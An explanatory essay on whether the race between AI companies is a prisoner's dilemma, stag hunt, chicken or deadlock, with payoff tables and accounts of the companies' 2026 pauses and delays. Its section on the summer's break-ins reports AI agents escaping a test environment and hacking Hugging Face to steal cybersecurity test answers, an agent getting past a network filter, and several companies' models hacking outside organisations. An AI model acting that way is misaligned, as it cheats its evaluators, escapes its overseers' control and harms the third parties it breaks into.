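# The prisoner's dilemma in AI development, and the choices of executives who feel trapped by competition

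## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and how is it applied to AI companies?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, use it to describe arms races, price wars and pollution. People also use it to explain why companies that worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence keep building it as fast as they can.

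In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Other leaders of American AI firms, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon backed the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a mathematical study of when rival firms will slow down, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) name one obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. This reasoning fits a prisoner's dilemma but also some other games, and a remedy that works in one game can fail in another.

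### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times to test whether real people would play as the new theory predicted, but the two often cooperated instead. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added a story about prisoners to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists at Stanford to follow. Tucker usually gets credit for the name as well, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), it first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

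In the story, a prosecutor keeps two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge, and both serve a short sentence. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

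Points can replace prison terms, and more points mean a better result. In each cell, the first number is A's score and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating. B has the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

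An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here because a player who switches to cooperation alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The prisoners' separate cells therefore matter less than the story suggests. Even if the two could talk and promised each other silence, each would still gain by breaking the promise unless something outside the game punished the breach.

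In this table, greed and fear both give a player a reason to defect. Greed is the desire to get 5 rather than 3 when the other player cooperates, and fear is the desire to get 1 rather than 0 when the other player defects.

### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Each of the four results has a conventional letter: T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. Assigning the same four numbers to the letters in a different order produces a different game.

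| Game | Ordering | T, R, P, S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 3, 5, 1, 0 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | one defects and the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | both defect |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with two people who each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Each does best by keeping their own cap and receiving the other as a gift, so neither gives theirs up and they never swap. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. *Making Good Choices*, a textbook on practical reasoning, gives the everyday example of a group assignment that succeeds only if everyone pitches in. Chicken is the game of two drivers speeding towards each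 other. It also describes two flatmates with a filthy kitchen, each hoping the other will clean it but willing to clean it alone rather than live in the dirt. If each cap owner instead preferred their own cap, the game would be deadlock, and neither would want to trade.

Whether a player should cooperate depends on trust in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability that one player assigns to the other cooperating. In the stag hunt above, cooperating is worth 5*p* on average and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), so defecting is better at every value of *p*. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that a lack of trust is the main barrier in a stag hunt, while in a prisoner's dilemma a player who expects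 cooperation should respond by defecting. Players in a stag hunt may defect out of fear, but not greed. In chicken the motive is greed rather than fear, since a player who is sure that the other will defect would rather give way.

Deadlock deserves more attention than it usually gets, because from outside it looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Both players defect, but in deadlock they don't regret the outcome, because they prefer it to mutual cooperation. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on why states sometimes cooperate, Oye (1985) advised analysts who observe conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a shared gain. The advice also applies to AI. Two companies building as fast as they can might be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt where neither trusts the other, or they might prefer a world in which everyone races. An observer cannot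 tell which from their behaviour alone.

### More than two players

The economist Mancur Olson extended the problem to groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest often will not band together to pursue it, though many social scientists had assumed they would. Each member bears the full burden of their own contribution, receives only a share of the benefit it creates, and benefits from other people's contributions whether or not they contribute themselves. This is a collective action problem, in which the group would gain if its members cooperated but each member's own incentives work against it.

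In a standard laboratory game, five players start with 10 points each and may put them in a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and splits it equally among the players. A player who puts in 10 points gets back only 6 from that contribution and so loses 4, whatever the others do. Yet everyone ends with 30 points if all contribute, compared with 10 if nobody does. With more players and the same tripling, each contributor gets back less of their own contribution and loses more.

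A single free rider in this game still leaves the four contributors with 24 each, far more than the 10 they would have if nobody contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a worse kind of defector, which the philosopher Philip Pettit named the foul dealer. A lone foul dealer leaves the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Pettit's example is disarmament, where the last armed party can subjugate the rest. An AI developer that expects a lone racer to earn somewhat more than its share has a free-rider problem and might put up with it. One that expects the lone racer to take the whole market, or to gain power over everyone else, fears a foul dealer and has a much stronger reason not to hold back first.

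### More than one round

Everything so far assumes that the players meet only once. In comments on Flood and Dresher's draft, John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, pointed out that a game of a hundred rounds is different because each player can reward or punish what the other did earlier.

Suppose that after every round the players will meet again with probability *w*, which game theorists call the shadow of the future, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3 points now, 3*w* from the next round, 3*w*² from the one after, and so on, for a total of 3/(1 − *w*). A player who defects now gets 5 points, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). The two totals are equal when *w* is one half, and cooperating earns more when *w* is higher. In general, defecting gives no advantage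 if *w* is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

The result has limits. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, so a long future makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The rule also requires each player to see what the other did, and Oye accordingly treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as a condition in its own right. And if both players know which round is the last, the logic unravels. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there; that leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start. (Real people mostly ignore this argument until the last few rounds.)

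A race with a decisive end weakens cooperation in two ways. It lowers *w*, since a winner who is far enough ahead never has to deal with the loser again. It also raises T, because a single well-timed defection may take the whole prize. If T goes from 5 to 50 in the example, *w* must rise from 50 per cent to about 96 per cent before restraint becomes the better choice. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make the same point about AI: if progress is fast enough, development may resemble a game that companies play only once, which weakens their reasons to cooperate. They also describe a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody finishes, and in 2019 they thought the case for a definitive endpoint was speculative. How much a chief executive values a rival's future goodwill depends largely on whether they expect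 the race to end.

### Putting two AI companies in the table

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, apply the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies by defining what it means to cooperate or defect. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which includes testing its systems, studying their social effects, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that fails its tests. It defects if its investment falls below that level.

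One company cuts its safety testing to gain speed, which raises its expected place in the race and lowers its rival's. The rival cuts its own testing to recover. Both companies end up roughly where they started relative to each other, but with riskier products. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, similarly describes companies that all invest less in safety than they would prefer while keeping similar positions. In the table of points, two careful companies get 3 each, two hasty ones get 1 each, and a careful company with a hasty rival gets 0 while the rival gets 5.

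It is easy to miss that Askell and colleagues do not commit themselves to a strict prisoner's dilemma. On their definition, companies face a collective action problem if all would gain from cooperating but each believes it should defect *given what it expects the others to do*. That covers a stag hunt among companies that distrust each other. Their condition for cooperating is the calculation used above, with *p* again standing for confidence in the rival:

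*p*R + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)P

Five changes can therefore make a company more likely to be careful: more confidence that its rival will be careful, a better result when both are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result when everyone cheats. Liability law, for instance, reduces the gain from cheating, because a company that rushed out a harmful product may have to pay for the harm.

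This use of the prisoner's dilemma assumes that each company is a single decision-maker that seeks profit. Askell and colleagues say they do not believe this of real companies. They adopt the assumption as a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A real developer has a chief executive, a board, investors and staff, who may well rank the four outcomes differently.

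It also assumes that cooperating is a yes-or-no choice. In practice, companies can spend more or less on safety, may spend too little without realising it, and may disagree about whether a rival has kept its word.

The largest assumption is the number of points in each cell. T is high because there is a prize for arriving first, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, whose research they can copy. The payoffs also depend on the period over which a company counts its gains. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a two-company game whose single rounds have the deadlock ordering: 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 each if both are unsafe, 1 each if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. In a single round, two unsafe companies therefore do better than two safe ones, but risk builds up over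 the race. Two companies that always play safe expect 59 points each in total, while two that never do expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so playing unsafe leaves both worse off once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent. Whether actual developers face payoffs of this shape is disputed.

### Safety spending and speed are different choices

People who talk about an "AI race" often conflate two decisions: how much to spend on making a given model safe, and how fast to build the next one. Askell and colleagues apply the prisoner's dilemma to safety spending. They note that companies which agree not to compete on safety can still compete in research and development. Two developers could honour such an agreement, each doubling its safety budget, and still release their next models sooner than planned.

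Other papers treat speed as the choice instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a matrix in which defecting means racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The paper attributes this view to those who favour racing, and rejects it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose only their speed, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither can change. Danger begins when the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed that knowledge, and ends only if the firms wait for the knowledge to catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this model with one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed.

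A company's choices about speed and safety spending affect each other. Thorough testing takes time, and staff and computing power used for safety can't be used to build the next model. But a company can spend generously on safety and still refuse to slow down. So evidence that competition reduces safety budgets does not establish an executive's claim that no company can slow down alone.

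## What do AI executives say traps them, and what happened when one slowed down alone?

The heads of frontier AI companies say they would like more time but can't take it, because someone else would keep going. They rarely say they want to race. They differ on who would keep going, and on whether slowing down alone is impossible or would only put their company at a disadvantage.

### The claim in their own words

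At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would welcome a somewhat slower pace so that society could get the transition right. Amodei agreed that more time would be better, but he said America's geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed, and an agreement with them to slow down would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out. If he was right, the American companies are in something like a stag hunt between players who already trust each other, and the prisoner's dilemma is between countries.

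In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the same month, Amodei named another obstacle. According to Quartz, he argues that the "trap" is the trillions of dollars at stake; that motive is greed rather than fear.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers warned in a joint public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then accelerate beyond human control. They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi points out that they wanted a mechanism for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

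A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, about a quarter of them anonymous. A few days later Willison gave the number as 1,324. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies, according to thezvi.

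The Decoder noted that the signatories did not all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause, not a pause itself.

Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed the "need" to pace development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. He said pacing was "in everyone's interest". If he meant it, he would rather everyone held back than everyone raced, and OpenAI is not in a deadlock. But an executive who intended to race whatever happened could also have signed or praised the statement, since neither required giving anything up.

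Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported the statement as an admission that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. The signatories made a weaker claim, that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down. A company under that pressure can still slow down and accept the consequences.

Some of the pressure comes from investors rather than rivals. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reads the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but he adds that in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Even executives who sincerely wanted to go slower had to think about how the market would react. (Altman said that month that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own offering.)

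### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, sets out the safeguards that the company should have before it trains or releases more capable models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place, which is the step that the signatories describe as so hard. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

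The company defended the change on safety grounds. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could then end up less safe, it said, than if nobody had paused. This is Pettit's foul dealer again, except that the public is harmed rather than the other players. The argument holds only if the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that would overtake it, and every developer is inclined to believe it is more careful than its rivals.

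The exception for a company with a clear lead follows from the same reasoning, because a leader can wait for a while and still be in front. But it also gives a company that wants to be free to pause a reason to get ahead first, which means building faster. Amodei (2026) concedes a version of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it because they would otherwise lose recruits and customers. He thinks the strategy works best when Anthropic is in front, and admits that being in front also accelerates the field.

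Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, counts the new policy among the signs that the company has become an ordinary competitor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through his list, which also attributes to Anthropic the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied at length, listing decisions that had put the company at a disadvantage, including its delay in releasing a model called Mythos.

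### The pauses after the summer's break-ins

Most of the slowdowns of 2026 came after a company's own models had done something alarming. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One of the models involved was a research prototype, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted. That step had little commercial cost, because the company had never intended to release the prototype.

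Altman said that the breach had also forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 18 August the company announced that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Six days later, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

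OpenAI began a second pause in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Whatever the reason, the pause was much broader than the one in August, and OpenAI set no end date.

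News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers about unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a nearly finished product is a larger sacrifice than a two-week pause, but by late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

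At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. A month later it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company because of a misconfigured test. In September Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

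Similar accidents at the companies in the same few months are a simpler explanation for why they held back than one company setting an example that the others followed. Google also had an accident, disclosing on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

These pauses are also weak evidence about the trap, because each company had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, a police investigation (Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible) and the loss of customers' trust. OpenAI had also promised in its safety policy to halt development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk, and several outside experts told Fortune that the July breach might have crossed that line. In the payoff table, an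 accident lowers T, the reward for pressing on while others hold back. The executives' claim is about the harder case, in which the model works, customers want it, and the danger falls mostly on other people.

### Two delays without an accident

Two of Anthropic's decisions come closer to that case. The first was to hold back Mythos from February to June 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the decision in October, writing that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" in those four months. The delay was the longest voluntary one of the year and the only one for which an executive has estimated the competitive loss. But Amodei is an interested party, and he made the estimate months later while answering critics.

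OpenAI later slowed down too, but under government pressure rather than in response to Anthropic's example, so a two-player game does not fully describe what happened. In April, Anthropic revealed that the unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. According to Axios, this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. In June and July, according to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they saw similar capabilities in it.

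Anthropic announced the second delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He said that no security or safety incident lay behind the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him.

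The six-week delay applies to the start of pretraining, but news reports often confused it with two other decisions. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to the model's public release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably, and had limited its own staff's use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

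UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the pause, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than a hundred others were due to follow. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, points out that the company also kept releasing new products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

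Amodei's decision seems inconsistent with the policy his company had adopted in February. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that none has a secure lead, yet Anthropic delayed anyway. Anthropic can evidently hold back alone, but it now has more discretion over whether to do so and when to stop than it had under the old pledge.

### What did waiting cost?

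Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". The usual gap between American companies is "a few months", and if that means three, a six-week delay equals nearly half of it. He puts Chinese developers six to twelve months behind, so the same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used his group's model of AI progress to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The median answer was two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. This can be much shorter than six weeks because, if researchers keep running experiments while the big run waits, they can start in January with better methods than they had in November and make up much of the lost time.

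In the same model, a rule that drew less attention matters more. Anthropic said that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later.

Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position relative to rivals, while Lifland is talking about when the danger arrives. Still, if Lifland is roughly right, the delay made time for security work and sacrificed little. But it is a poor test of whether a company can withstand slowing down, because a delay that barely changes when capabilities arrive should not be expected to ruin a company.

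Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise is very weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The delay was also no longer news, because Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was putting off pretraining by "more than a month", and had warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

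The prospectus is better evidence than the share price. Investors could read about the delay there, where a false statement carries legal risk, and they still bought $81 billion of shares. Nobody can say whether they would have paid more without the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at $2 trillion on its first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion by the time of the essay, but the whole stock market was falling then, so the drop doesn't show what effect the delay had.

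AI shares had also fallen in September, when the heads of several companies called for a general slowdown. Together with the rise on 30 November, this suggests that investors may mind an industry-wide slowdown more than a short delay at one company. In a prisoner's dilemma they should mind the lone delay more, because the player who holds back alone gets the worst result. The comparison is rough, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed in September and the falls were in other companies' shares. Still, shareholders may rank the four outcomes differently from their executives.

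Product rankings and revenue can't yet show an effect from Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google says Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, took first place on a ranking of coding agents by the firm Artificial Analysis. The delay did not cause that, because a model that started pretraining in November would not have been on sale by the 18th. Any loss of customers will appear only when the next Claude is released, and even then nobody will be able to see how Anthropic would have done if it had started on time. The company's speed was also changing for other reasons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company could lose six weeks and still look faster than before.

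OpenAI responded to the announcement within hours but did not announce a delay of its own. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and asked the whole industry to agree on common safety rules. Without such rules, they argued, a careful company would lose out to competitors that ignore the risks. They did not specify a threshold or a date.

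Even a rival that wanted to match Anthropic's delay would have had trouble confirming that it had happened. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin training. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might be able to check, but OpenAI and Google can't. They can see that a product is late or has disappeared from the schedule, but not whether a training run that begins in January was originally planned for November.

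## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a different game?

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends mainly on how much danger one more racing company adds. Executives describe a race that each of them would join whatever the others did, as players would in a prisoner's dilemma. Joining regardless makes sense only if it adds little to the risk of a catastrophe that would also hit the company that joins. A small change in that added risk can turn the game between two companies into a stag hunt or a game of chicken.

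### One race, four games

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to race or hold back. A catastrophe would cost each of them 100 points, whoever caused it. A company that races alone gains 5 points in market position and its rival loses 5. If both race, neither gains on the other. The chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if neither races and 10 per cent if both do. (The numbers are invented.)

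If both hold back, each company expects to lose 2 points, which is 2 per cent of 100. If both race, each expects to lose 10. The other two payoffs depend on the chance of catastrophe when only one company races. If that chance is 6 per cent, the racer expects 5 − 6 = −1 and the company that held back expects −5 − 6 = −11.

| Chance of catastrophe with one racer | Race alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
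|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −1 | −2 | −10 | −11 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 9% | −4 | −2 | −10 | −14 | Stag hunt |
| 3% | 2 | −2 | −10 | −8 | Chicken |
| 6%, and each racer gains 10 from its own faster progress | 9 | −2 | 0 | −11 | Deadlock |

In the first three rows, racing gains a company 5 points if its rival holds back and saves it from losing 5 if its rival races. Each extra percentage point of risk subtracts 1 point, so a company should race if racing adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk.

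If the risk is 6 per cent when only one company races, the first racer adds 4 percentage points and the second adds another 4, so racing is worthwhile whatever the rival does. If that risk is 9 per cent, the first racer adds 7 points, which is too much to be worthwhile, but the second adds only 1, so racing is worthwhile only if the rival races too. If it is 3 per cent, the first racer adds 1 point and the second adds 7, so each company wants to be the only one racing.

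The 9 per cent case fits if the danger comes from the technology itself, because once one company has built a system that nobody can control, a second such system makes little difference. The 3 per cent case fits if the danger comes from haste, because a company that is well ahead has time to test its models, while two companies that are close together rush their testing.

In the last row, each company also gains 10 points from its own faster progress, for instance because better models bring in new customers. If both companies race, each now gets 0, which is better than the −2 each would get if both held back.

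Nobody should race if a lone racer and a second racer would each add more than 5 percentage points, because holding back would then be better whatever the rival did. Grace (2026) takes this possibility seriously in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good for the racer even on selfish grounds, and that the companies' hurry doesn't prove otherwise.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) finds a similar range of games in the decision to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then does the same. In his model, a player who starts gains 1 but exposes both players to an expected loss of *r*. If the losses add up when both start, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at *r* = 3/4. At 1/4 both players start and both benefit, and at 3/2 neither starts. But if two such processes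 are no more dangerous than one, *r* = 3/2 produces something close to a stag hunt. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between these two assumptions about the combined risk.

Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other can't save a flammable house by holding back, and so may as well enjoy some candles too. Conitzer thinks people would end up in such an absurd position only by habit. The neighbours used to light tiny, harmless candles, and now that the shops sell only huge ones, each still expects the other to light them. AI companies may likewise expect each other to press ahead because they always have.

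### The suicide region

In the 6 per cent case, a worse catastrophe would stop both companies from racing. If the loss were 200 points instead of 100, each racer would add 8 points of expected loss to gain 5 in position. Economist David Tan argues instead, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first posted in December 2025), that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race.

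His model has two players who are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first pays a cost and, if the system is safe, wins the prize. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss. Take a prize of 25, a cost of 10, a catastrophe of 100, an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe, and nothing for second place. The two players then expect:

- first to deploy: 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10
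- second: −0.2 × 100 = −20

Each player would rather deploy first, even though deploying loses 10 points on average. If the catastrophe takes away 200 points, the payoffs fall to −30 for deploying first and −40 for not, and deploying first is still better by 10. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a player compares them.

With these numbers, a player wants to deploy first when the prize exceeds 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region". Doubling the harm from the catastrophe raises the top of the range to 62.5 and leaves the bottom at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss.

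Tan concludes that remedies must change something that differs between first and second place. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's example, the deposit would have to be 200, twice what each player loses in the catastrophe, and Tan admits that nobody could post such a sum against global ruin. Another remedy is to give the runner-up a share of the prize. In the same example, a 40 per cent share would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players together.

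He also predicts that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race unless it changes the payoffs. The pauses after the summer's break-ins do not contradict this, because those accidents threatened mainly the companies responsible, and harm that falls on one company does not cancel out.

### Does waiting change the chance of disaster?

The risk of catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. In both cases someone deploys at the same moment, with the same 80 per cent chance of safety. He defends this comparison by saying that his players are already racing, so each takes the other's acceleration as given. He contrasts his model with the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. By Tan's account, the players in that model choose before the race begins,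 and stable cooperation is possible once the risk outweighs the advantage of going first.

Yet in Tan's own equations, the chance of safety rises with the time spent on safety research. Suppose one company waits, and its rival, under less pressure, deploys later with a 90 per cent chance of safety. The company that waited would then expect −10, the same as if it had deployed first. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 200, waiting would give −20 and deploying first −30, so the size of the disaster matters again, and a larger one favours waiting.

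*Against racing to AGI* contends that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which suggests that a rival might slow down if a company did. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that waiting helps, because it lets safety knowledge catch up. But Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies spend the time on safeguards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities as better operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

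If both players wait, each gets 0. If both rush and each has an even chance of being first, each expects −15. A player who deploys alone gets −10, and one who waits alone gets −20, which makes the game a stag hunt. Deploying has a negative expected value in the suicide region by definition, so a player who was sure that the other would wait would wait too. Both waiting is therefore an equilibrium, and a better one than the equilibrium Tan's players are in, where both rush.

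Reaching the good outcome may still be very hard. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both players are far from deploying, but to set off a sprint near the end, when the player that is behind sees it is about to lose.

The catastrophe also stays in the calculation if the players differ in how careful they are. A company that gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent has an extra reason to go first, worth 10 points if a catastrophe means losing 100. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may be the most eager to build it first. By the same formula, a company that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to let the rival win, though Tan does not discuss this case.

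### The case that it is a prisoner's dilemma

People who see a prisoner's dilemma tend to think the prize for coming first is enormous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind permanently. He thought any agreement to hold back would be very unstable, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. He was writing about the United States and China, but companies could reason the same way.

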